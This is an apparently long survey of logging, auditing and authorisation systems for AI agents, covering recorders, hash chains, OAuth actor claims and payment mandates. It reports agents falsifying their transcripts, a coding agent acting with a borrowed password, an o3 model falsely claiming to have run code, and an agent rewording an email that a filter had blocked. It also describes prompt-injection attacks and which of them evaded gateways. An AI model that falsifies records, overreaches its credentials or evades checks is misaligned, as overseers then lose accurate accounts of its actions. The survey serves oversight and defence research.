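In most systems, the record comes from the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate record kept by a program outside the harness revealed the falsification each time.

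Harnesses can also leave events out of a log when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model to send one call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The rest of the record is accurate, and a reader has no reason to suspect a gap.

An agent that can write to its own record may also falsify it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. But a recorder outside the agent captures less in some respects. Kuan put Halo-record inside the agent's software because a recorder that handles only calls to the model would miss emails and database reads handled by the agent's own code. Using both seems better, because the inner record can show why the agent did something and the outer one can show what the inner one left out.

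### Recording before acting

If a recorder writes its entry after an act and the software crashes in between, the supplier has an acceptance that the company has no entry for. Databases deal with a similar problem through write-ahead logging. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database describes each change in a log before making it. *L3M* (2026) and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) apply this order to agents, so the entry exists before the email tool starts.

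If the recorder writes an entry before the agent acts, the log can contain an entry for an email that never went out. The recorder should keep that entry, since a log that permits deletions is of little use as evidence, and add a second entry with the outcome, such as "sent" or "mail server refused". After a crash, the second entry may be missing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* marks such an act "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

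*Nexus* (2026) explains that a log can't show whether an outside operation took effect if nobody recorded the result, so someone has to check with the mail server or the supplier. If the agent tries again without checking, the company may end up with two contracts. Giving each order a unique number reduces this risk, as long as the supplier's system recognises repeats.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports tests in which commands kept running after a user pressed "Stop", so stopping an agent doesn't prove that its commands have stopped. A power cut could also erase a log entry, because the harness hands entries to the operating system before the tool starts but doesn't force them onto the disk.

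An agent can rarely take back a payment or a message, whereas a database can usually undo a half-finished change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, recommends linking every act that can't be undone to the records that justified it. If a price list turns out to be wrong, the operator can then find every quotation that relied on it. The operator should also list acts with unknown outcomes in the contract register, as possible commitments, until somebody has checked them, because a missing entry could cost $10,800 and a false one can be corrected with a phone call.

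### Where the argument stops

Even a well-placed recorder misses some commitments. It can capture the agent's click on "Subscribe" on a supplier's website, but not what the supplier's server does next. If the agent also ticked a box for monthly reorders, the supplier's system will create each later order without further action by the agent. The operator's only evidence is the first click and whatever part of the page the recorder saved.

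People can pass on an agent's words through channels that the log doesn't cover. An employee may ask the agent to draft a reply to a supplier, then paste it into a personal email or read it out over the phone. The agent's log will contain the draft but no evidence that anyone used it.

An agent that finds a password, as the coding agent at PocketOS did, may be able to act from a computer outside the operator's network. The recorder might capture the command that starts a program there, but not what the program does afterward.

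The condition for completeness also guarantees that a promise is captured, but not that it is recognized as a promise, so it doesn't help with promises hidden in ordinary text, like the one in the $10,800 example. Zhao similarly says that the fields of a record can't show whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

### What full logs cost

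To settle every dispute, a log would have to contain the text of each message the agent read or sent, and much of that text concerns people. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can edit. The usual compromise is to put only hashes of the messages in the chain and store the encrypted text elsewhere. The operator can then erase a message by destroying its encryption key, and the chain can still be verified.

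Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each entry, so the operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But each batch also has a master key that can recreate the keys for all its entries. A court that obtained the master key could read the whole batch, and an operator that wants to erase one entry has to destroy that entry's key and also destroy or replace the master key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that erasing entries this way always satisfies the GDPR.

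Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments of tool calls. This protects customers, but the operator then has to find the original email somewhere else to show that it contained the words "twelve months". The hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches the original, but nobody can recover a lost email from it. Hashing also hides short values such as prices poorly, because anyone can hash every likely value and look for a match.

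If a purchasing agent handles emails to the company's lawyers, a full log will contain copies of them, and giving that log to an outside party can forfeit legal privilege in some jurisdictions. A witness that receives only a count and a hash avoids this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly for privacy and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. This also removes evidence of why the agent acted, and such evidence helped investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

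Retention periods involve a similar trade-off. Deleting logs after six months limits the harm from a leak, but the contract in the example runs for twelve months, and a supplier may have years to sue. The operator could delete most of the trace early and keep the messages that created obligations, if it can identify them.

The hashes themselves take up little storage. Entries in Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system take 512 bytes each, or about 51 megabytes per 100,000, not counting the separately stored text. The effect on speed can matter more. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), saving authorisations and log entries durably roughly halved the rate at which the software could process actions. Reading the log may be the largest burden. Help Net Security calculates that a person checking one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to review the roughly 17,600 actions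 in the Hugging Face attack.

Zhao recommends that the independent recorder keep only the fields needed to decide the question at hand, with limits on access and retention. For a purchasing agent, these might be the supplier, the price, the contract length and a hash of the message. A person or program would still have to read the message to fill in the contract length.

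## Laboratory tests of recording systems

Several researchers have built recorders for AI agents and tested them, mostly for speed, resistance to tampering and ability to stop attacks. These results provide little evidence about unrecorded commitments. A tester can show that a log is complete only by comparing it with a separate account of what the agent did, and few of the tests below included one. A test must also include promises in ordinary text to show that a recorder would help with contracts, but no test of a recorder scored whether the system detected a promise.

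### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start with an auditor who must reach a verdict on one of an agent's actions. The verdict has five parts, and each depends on a different property of the log. The examples in the last column apply their conditions to a purchasing agent.

| Condition | Main measure | How a purchasing agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the needed fields in each entry | It shows that an email went out but not the text |
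| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the log | It omits that a filter blocked the agent's first email and the agent reworded it |
| Policy checkability | Share of the operator's rules that the log can decide | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions traceable to whoever started the task | It names a sub-agent but not the buyer who set the task |
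| Evidence integrity | Rank on a four-level scale, from unprotected to signed | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

Suppose the agent accepts ten offers by email and two on suppliers' websites, but the log records only the emails. The log's coverage is 10/12, or 83%. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an acceptance (time, recipient, text and result) and the log keeps only the time and result, its fidelity is 2/4, or 50%.

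The twelve in the coverage formula is the actual number of acceptances, which has to come from a source outside the log. Nian and colleagues define the measure but report no coverage rate for any system, and they leave each operator to decide what score is good enough.

### A missing approval field

Their central proposition, mentioned earlier, is that a log can't decide a rule if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule requires.

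Take a company that requires a manager to approve every email to a supplier before it goes out, and keeps this log:

| Time | Tool | Recipient | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Email | Supplier A | "We accept $400" | Sent |
| 11:32 | Email | Supplier B | "We accept $650" | Sent |

The manager approved the 09:10 email by phone and never saw the other email, but nothing in the log distinguishes the two. More entries of the same kind would not help. An "approved by" column would help only if the software always filled it in. Otherwise, a blank could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues see the same ambiguity in missing phases, and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to resolve it.

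The paper acknowledges that the proposition is "not a deep result". The proof takes one step. A rule is decidable only if the log has every required field, so the rule can't be decided from a log that lacks one. That is nearly a definition, and it's slightly too strict. For example, if a rule requires both a manager's approval and a price under $5,000, an entry for $6,000 proves a violation even if the log has no approval field. The proposition holds only if "required" means that the missing field's value could still change the verdict.

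Unlike the entries in Zhao's proof, discussed earlier, these entries reach the log but contain too little information. That is probably easier to fix, because the operator can see which columns the log has. But the fix works only for rules about structure. If the company wanted to require approval only for emails that accept a price, somebody would have to judge what each email meant. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

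### A code scan with 617 findings

Nian and colleagues support their framework with tests of three tools, which work before, during and after an agent's run. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the first, a scanner for use before deployment. It reads an agent's code and settings without running the agent, and uses 57 rules to look for dangerous patterns, such as a tool that passes the model's text straight to a database or a password left in a file.

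The scanner produced 617 findings in six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. It placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier.

Nian and colleagues argue that projects which fail basic security checks are unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. They acknowledge that the findings are a proxy. The proxy is weak because the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe target injection, credentials and permissions, not logging. A program with an unsafe database tool could still keep an excellent log, and passing the security checks doesn't show that a program keeps any log at all. A scan could instead check whether the code that sends email also writes a log entry. Nian and colleagues suggest this kind of check but report no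 results from one.

The raw count of 617 may also overstate the number of flaws. Zhang and colleagues found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a benchmark they compiled themselves, with six false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. They mention no such sorting for the 617. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that the scanner identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent toolkit, and warns that a flaw found by reading code may be impossible to trigger in a real run.

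### A recorder that checks each call first

Aegis works during a run, intercepting the model's tool calls before they reach the tools. It extracts the text from each call's arguments, checks it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record in every case.

According to Nian and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. Few users would notice this, since a model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

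The timing result is the most useful of these because it removes one objection to recording tool calls. The perfect blocking score is less informative because the 48 attacks were not a random sample, and an attacker who knew the rules could write new attacks to get around them. Even with a random sample of that size, zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, and none is described as a message to a supplier. An email reading "happy to go ahead on those terms" contains no obvious sign of risk, so Aegis would probably allow it and store the full text without recognizing it as a commitment. Nian and colleagues also don't report comparing Aegis's records with a second account of the calls, so the tests don't show how many calls, if any, bypassed it.

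### Recovering authorship without logs

The third tool is for text that has lost its records of which agent wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers a document that several agents wrote together and that somebody then copied into an email or report.

A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and choosing among them. The method gives every agent a secret key and uses it to nudge these scores in a pattern too faint to spoil the text. An auditor who holds the keys can measure how well each token fits each agent's pattern. Since one token says very little, the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

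f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)] / w

Here x(j, a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key. The auditor slides the window along the text, looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes, and assigns each stretch between those places to one agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. If the agents had written equal shares, guessing would have scored 17% to 25%. Another test used transcripts of failed multi-agent runs, with the agents' names removed, to see whether the agent that caused the failure could be identified. With the method's help, the answer was right in only 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, so an auditor who relied on it to assign blame would usually be wrong. Comparison methods scored between zero and 4.17%. The two tests used different data and measured different things,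 so the gap between their results doesn't show how much accuracy falls when names are removed.

Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that every agent is honest and was using its key when it wrote. The method therefore can't identify who wrote past emails from an agent that wasn't using a key, or messages from a supplier's agent that has no key. A seven-word acceptance may also be too short to attribute, because it has so few tokens to average. Even a correct result only identifies who wrote a message and doesn't show whether it was sent.

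*Auditable Agents* lists among its limitations that all three tools come from its own authors, who would welcome independent replication. They also have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Until somebody does, their results show that parts of the job are feasible, and the framework is the more useful contribution. The framework ends with an "Auditability Card" of six questions for developers: one for each condition, and one on what happens when logs go missing. A company buying an agent could send those questions to the vendor today.

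### Tampering tests on Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system publishes hashes of its log on a blockchain, tested how much each layer of protection adds. They generated streams of up to 10,000 artificial events and recorded them with five versions of the system, from plain text logging to the full design. Each entry in the full design has eight parts: the proposed action, the rules applied, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the information used, the software version and any delegation.

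They then tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries. Plain logging detected none of the changes. A hash chain detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees raised detection to 100%. When the operator kept two conflicting versions of the log, only the published hashes showed that the versions differed.

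Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. The system also closed and signed a batch once every hundred events, which took around 30 milliseconds. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the assumed prices.

The search results are more relevant to a company trying to find a promise its agent made. In one invented incident, the researchers looked for the rule check that applied to a destructive command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers chose the questions and knew the answers, and they acknowledge that plain logging is a weak baseline. Structured search also helps only when there is a field for the information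 sought. None of the eight parts is for obligations, so a search for twelve-month contracts would still have to use keywords.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of the system. Their tests could not have measured it, because the generator fed every event directly to the recorder. They also replayed 38 real events from five runs of the coding harness SWE-agent, but took these from SWE-agent's own records. Dai and colleagues found that those records omit replies that the harness rejects, so a replay can't include them.

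### The claim that no action lacks evidence

Muruaga (2026) claims in *Bounded Agents* that the system's audit trail is complete, meaning that "no executed action lacks evidence".

The system puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. Before each action, the gateway checks the agent's identity, its permissions, the task and policy version, any approval needed, the evidence store and the declared purpose of the session. It also tracks earlier actions, so even if an agent has permission to read confidential files and to email outsiders, the gateway can forbid it to do both in one session. If the evidence store is unreachable, the gateway blocks the action.

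The claim depends on the completeness condition described earlier. Muruaga assumes this condition is met, meaning that all tool calls go through the gateway and no attacker can compromise the gateway or the evidence store.

The assumption about tool calls is the more doubtful one for a business agent. If a tool runs code, the gateway may see only a request to run a script that then sends three emails. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, notes that checks on tool calls may miss some execution paths, and that systems that confine processes and network requests can cover those paths. Muruaga's gateway would need that kind of confinement before "no executed action" could include the three emails.

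Muruaga acknowledges that the evidence store's hash chain, like any other, can't reveal the deletion of its last entries. An entry's listed contents include the gateway's decision but not the action's result, so an email that the mail server rejected would look the same as one that reached the supplier.

Muruaga's main experiments used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel and chat tools. To imitate a model under an attacker's control, Muruaga inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Without the gateway's checks, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded, depending on the setting, but none succeeded with the checks on. The checks also cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. However, they blocked some legitimate work. In a separate test, the share of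 assigned tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approvals.

Eighteen attacks still got through. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task, such as adding a calendar entry when the task also involved adding one. The same problem arises with an unauthorised acceptance, because the gateway treats both "we accept for twelve months" and "please send a quotation" as outgoing emails. Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check the content of individual calls.

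These experiments tested security, not whether the records were complete. The checks ran inside AgentDojo's tool loop, so no tool call could bypass them. In one test, Muruaga cut off the evidence store and confirmed that the gateway would not act without it, but does not report comparing the store's entries with the actions that took effect. That comparison would have taken little work, because AgentDojo already tracks the state of its simulated world to judge whether an attack worked.

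### Logs checked against a separate account

*Right to History* made a small comparison of this kind. Its test script submitted 20 actions, and the log recorded 15. The other five were outside the agent's permissions, and the system by design does not log actions it refuses. That is reasonable for a list of completed actions, but an operator who wanted to review runs with refusals first could not use the log to find them.

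| System | Test material | Median time per action | Separate account of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, in Nian and colleagues | 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls | 8.3 ms, including a request to a server | None reported |
| Agent Flight Recorder, in Bindschaedler and colleagues | Up to 10,000 generated events and 38 replayed ones | About 0.05 ms | The generated events, all fed to the recorder |
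| Bounded Agents, in Muruaga | Simulated office, bank, travel and chat tasks | About 0.05 ms, excluding writes to the evidence store | The simulator's state, used only to score tasks and attacks |
| The recorder in *Right to History* | 20 submitted actions | 0.7 to 1.3 ms, including storage | The script's list of 20 actions |

The times can't be used to rank the systems because they cover different work on different machines. Muruaga's figure excludes the step that the completeness claim depends on. Even the slowest system is fast enough for an agent that sends emails.

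Dai and colleagues made the strongest comparison, checking a harness's log against an outside recorder and the model provider's copies. There seems to be little research on whether such logs are complete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, puts only one paper in its category for execution records and auditability. That paper's system, Agent-Sentry, learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injection attacks and let through 95.1% of harmless runs. These figures measure security rather than the completeness of a record.

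### Promises in messages and agents' reports of their acts

Experiments on finding promises in text come from a different field and began long before AI agents. Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell (2004), in *Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"*, trained programs to label emails by what the sender was doing, such as requesting, proposing or committing. For certain categories, more than 80% of the programs' flags were correct, and the programs found more than 50% of the messages they should have flagged. That might be good enough for a reminder tool, but a contract register that missed nearly half of a company's promises would be inadequate.

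Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*, found that programs could detect commitments reliably when the training and test emails came from the same collection, but performed worse when they came from different collections. Current language models may well do better, but an operator should still test a detector on its own agent's mail. The 2019 study also dealt with people's promises to do things, such as sending a report by the end of the day. A message that accepts "those terms" is harder to handle, because the detector has to work out what the terms were from a message that may be three messages earlier.

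Even a good detector would leave work for people. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails, 50 of which contain commitments, and the detector finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The detector would find 45 commitments, miss five and raise about 100 false alarms.

Asking an agent what it promised is no substitute for recording it, as the shop trials suggested. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Transluce, reported similar behaviour in an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run computer code when it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when challenged. The testers could tell that the claims were false because they knew which tools the model had. Newer models may be more accurate, but the result matters for any recorder that relies on the agent's own reports.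 The recorder in *Right to History* does, so a false report in the right format would enter its log with a valid Merkle proof.

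## Specifications for agent identity and authority

A recorder can log only the names and permissions it receives. If an agent's request carries only a password, the log entry will show whose password it was, but not which agent used it or what that agent was allowed to do. Several specifications put this information in the request, in a form that the receiving service can check and store.

### Shared logins

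Companies often give software a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. Suppose two purchasing agents and an overnight reordering script all use an account called svc-purchasing, and the order system logs "svc-purchasing accepted terms, 14:02". Any of the three could have accepted the terms. An investigator could look for the acceptance in each program's trace, but only if all three keep traces.

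When an agent uses an employee's login, or a borrowed credential like the one the PocketOS agent used, the service records the wrong person's name in its log because the login or credential is its only evidence of identity.

Giving every agent its own account helps, but the account must also be traceable to a person or company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has let any program register itself with a service and receive an identifier. South warns that this creates anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. Someone reading a log could then tell agent 4071 from agent 4072 but not whose agents they were.

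### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an app access their account on another service. The app receives an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission, and never sees the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines an extension that lets software trade one token for a new one that can name two parties.

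Say that Maria, a buyer, authorises a purchasing agent to place orders. The agent's software sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. The "subject token" identifies Maria and the "actor token" identifies the agent. The server checks both and, if company policy allows, issues a new token for the order system. A simplified version, with notes on the right, might look like this:

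```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.buyer.example",     issuer of the token
  "sub":   "maria@buyer.example",             person whose authority is in use
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" },   agent that is using it
  "aud":   "https://orders.buyer.example",    service that should accept it
  "scope": "orders.create",                   what the agent may do there
  "exp":   1790000000                         expires 21 Sept 2026, 14:13 UTC
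}
```

The order system verifies the token, confirms that it hasn't expired, and logs both names, Maria and purchasing-agent-7. The token's "act" (actor) claim shows that the agent placed the order for Maria, rather than Maria placing it herself.

The actor claim is optional. If the agent's software sends only Maria's token, the server has no actor to name in the new token, which then permits what Jones calls impersonation. The order system cannot distinguish the agent from Maria. Both kinds of token are valid OAuth, so a vendor's assurance that its agent "supports OAuth" is little evidence that actions can be attributed to the agent. A buyer should ask whether the tokens contain the actor claim and whether the receiving services log it.

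The agent's name can also disappear one step later. After an MCP server accepts an agent's token, it has to prove its own permission to the service behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub. According to South, MCP has not fully standardised this step, and developers often write their own solutions. A company can also put a gateway in front of an older system to swap the token for the simple key that the system expects. The older system then logs only the key. Only the gateway has a record with both names, and somebody has to be able to match its entries to the older system's log.

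### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose purchasing-agent-7 passes the negotiation to a second agent, which needs to reach the order system itself. The software exchanges the token again, and the server can put one actor claim inside another:

```
"act": { "sub": "negotiation-agent-2",
         "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" } }
```

The outermost name is the agent acting now, and the innermost is the first agent in the chain. An auditor reading from the inside out can see that Maria authorised the purchasing agent, which brought in the negotiation agent.

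The order system may use only the outermost name to decide whether to grant access. The standard makes the earlier names "informational only" (Jones). It also doesn't say how to treat an agent that exchanges a token twice. One server might list that agent once and another might list it twice, so the number of names may not match the number of handovers.

The names in the middle of the chain are the easiest to lose, because a server that drops them still issues a working token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the path across several exchanges. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that OAuth's different kinds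 of token have no consistent way to represent an actor or to mark whether that actor is an AI agent. Both documents are individual proposals to the IETF, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

Authority should shrink at each handover. If the purchasing agent may spend $5,000, the negotiation agent might need permission only to request quotations, not to accept them. The authorisation server can issue a weaker token for the second agent, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. South also describes token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the first agent add restrictions without contacting the server. Companies have not settled on a common way to use these methods across organisations.

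Neither method helps much if the first token is too broad. In token exchange, a request applies every permission it lists to every service it lists. An agent that asks to read prices and place orders, and names two suppliers, is requesting both permissions at both suppliers, even if it only needs to read prices at one and place orders with the other. Permission names are also coarse. For example, "orders.create" doesn't limit the dollar amount or contract length. A later OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows structured details such as an amount, but every receiving service has to interpret and enforce them.

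Expiry times limit the harm from a stolen or forgotten token, but less reliably in a chain of exchanged tokens. An exchange is a one-time event, and Jones lets each implementation decide whether cancelling the first token also cancels the tokens issued from it. Suppose the purchasing agent's token expires at 15:00, and at 14:50 the server gives the negotiation agent a one-hour token. If Maria cancels the first token at 14:55, the negotiation agent may be able to keep working until 15:50.

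Proposals for dealing with slow token cancellation include *AAP* (2026), which would pass cancellations between organisations within a fixed time. It is an individual's draft, although it appears on the IETF's site. South suggests also limiting how many times a token can be used, so that a token valid for one order can't place a second even if the cancellation arrives late.

Cancelling an agent's token doesn't undo the contracts it has already made. If the negotiation agent accepted terms at 14:52, before the cancellation, the company may still owe the money. If the agent accepted terms at 15:10, after the cancellation, a supplier that hadn't been told might still rely on apparent authority. The company should therefore log when it withdrew the agent's authority and when it told the supplier.

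### Identity, authority, intent and approval

Maria's token identifies the agent and its permission to create orders. It doesn't show what she asked the agent to buy or whether she saw this order before the agent sent it. Four separate facts are easy to confuse: identity (which agent acted), authority (what it had permission to do), intent (what the person asked for) and approval (who agreed to this particular act).

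*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a service may know exactly which agent sent a request without knowing whether the agent was authorized to make it for that person and that task. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments where people can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what the person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

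Existing identity standards can record approval too. South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication for agents that work while their users are away. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission, and the server contacts the user's phone. The request can carry a message, so the user could approve a contract as well as a payment. For example, the message might read "Accept a 12-month contract at $900 a month, total $10,800?"

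But the agent writes the message Maria sees. If it wrote "Approve $900 service?", her approval would be genuine and the company could still owe $10,800. The log needs to record both the message she saw and her answer. Asking her to approve everything wouldn't solve this, because people who get hundreds of such requests start approving them without reading.

### A purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

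Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It records authority and approval for purchases in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which authorises one specific purchase.

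Suppose Maria wants to buy an office chair for up to $300 from either of two shops without waiting at her screen. The steps below follow AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate that lists acceptable chairs and the two shops, and an open Payment Mandate with the $300 limit.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows Maria both drafts. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. AP2 bars language models from this role, so the agent can't change what she sees. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, which prevents another agent from using them.
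3. The agent chooses a chair at $280, and the shop signs a checkout with the item, price and terms.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so a later change to the price would break the match.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the Payment Mandate with Maria's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and with Maria's limits, then requests payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
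7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If Maria stays at her screen, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself.

The design assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message changes what an agent does, and it treats every model as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might pick the worse chair, but that chair should still be on Maria's list, come from one of the two shops, and cost no more than $300.

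The table shows which fields prove each of the four facts.

| Fact | OAuth token | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "act", read together with the issuer in "iss" | The agent's public key in "cnf", which must match its signature on the closed mandate |
| Authority | "scope", "aud" and "exp" | "constraints", such as permitted shops, items, amounts and dates |
| Intent | No field | The limits the user approved, without the original request |
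| Approval | No field | The signature on the closed mandate if the user was present, otherwise only the signature on the limits |

AP2's evidence of intent is the agent's interpretation of the user's request. The agent turns Maria's request into a list of chairs, using a method that AP2 leaves to the developer. If she asked for something suitable for a bad back and the agent listed three unsuitable models, her approval still covers that list. Checking the list against her request requires a separate copy of what she wrote.

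The signature may also come from the agent's provider. AP2 lets a merchant rely either on a credential that an outside issuer gave the user or on the provider. In the second arrangement, the provider signs after obtaining Maria's consent on its own screen. If she later disputes that she consented, the main evidence comes from the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

### The $900 service under a mandate

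A mandate would have stopped some of the payments under the $10,800 contract. Suppose the company had signed an open Payment Mandate for monthly payments to the supplier, with a total budget of $5,000. For each payment, the verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent, which the payment system in the original example did not do. The first five payments total $4,500 and pass. The sixth would bring the total to $5,400, so the verifier refuses it.

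The supplier would still have the email accepting twelve months. The budget would block payments after the fifth but would not end the obligation, and the refused sixth payment might be the first sign of a problem.

If the supplier sold the service through an AP2 checkout, the record would be better. AP2 doesn't specify what the merchant's signed checkout must contain, and a sample in the documentation includes "30-day returns" as well as the price. A checkout could state a twelve-month minimum in the same way, and the hash in the agent's mandate would cover it. But the built-in limits for a Checkout Mandate concern only merchants and items, so the agent could sign a two-year renewal clause without violating them. AP2 lets developers define new limits, such as a maximum contract length, but the merchant's software would have to support them.

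The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. The example budget is 1000.00 US dollars, without specifying whether a program should read the figure as dollars or cents. Software that read it as cents would stop the agent at $10.

After the sale, the agent and the merchant can have the Checkout Mandate, while the agent and the payment companies can have the Payment Mandate. An investigator can match the two using their shared hash. AP2 leaves retention periods, retrieval, and the delegation of mandates from one shopping agent to another out of scope. A company that uses an outside provider's agent should arrange to receive its own copies of mandates and receipts, because the specification doesn't guarantee that the provider will still have them in three years.

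### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies earlier in a purchase. Online shops block many automated visitors, so they need a way to tell a customer's agent from a program that copies prices or tests stolen cards. An approved agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's published key. The signed request can show whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, and can include information that helps the shop recognise the customer. The method is similar to Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal that South compares to a passport for agents.

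Mastercard's Agent Pay, introduced in April 2025, works mainly within the card payment itself. Mastercard registers agents and replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The bank that issued the card can then see that an agent is paying and apply the cardholder's limits. Visa has similar payment tokens under a separate programme, Intelligent Commerce, so the two companies' services overlap.

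In the dispute over the shirt that a user told an agent not to buy, Visa's signature would show the retailer that a recognised agent had reached the checkout, and Mastercard's payment token would show the bank which agent was paying. If the user had earlier given the agent general permission to shop, both checks could succeed even though this task allowed only a search, so neither alone would settle the dispute.

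Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the closer match to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google to give the companies in a payment a shared record of what the user approved. It could stop the shirt order if the record included "no purchase" and somebody checked it before taking the money. If nobody checked, the record would still help the user afterwards.

### Governance and adoption

Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association known for passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it, and that Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the same group. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents and how services distinguish agents from users. FIDO still has to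 review and develop the contributions, so AP2 version 0.2 is a starting point for a FIDO standard.

There is little public evidence on how many purchases use these schemes. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* reports that more than 60 companies were working with Google on AP2 around its launch, but that doesn't show how many of them accept mandates. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) writes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and that Meta told investors purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200. Birch used AI to check the facts in that article, so both claims need confirmation. Even if they are right, they show that people shop through agents, but not whether any of the purchases included a signed mandate.

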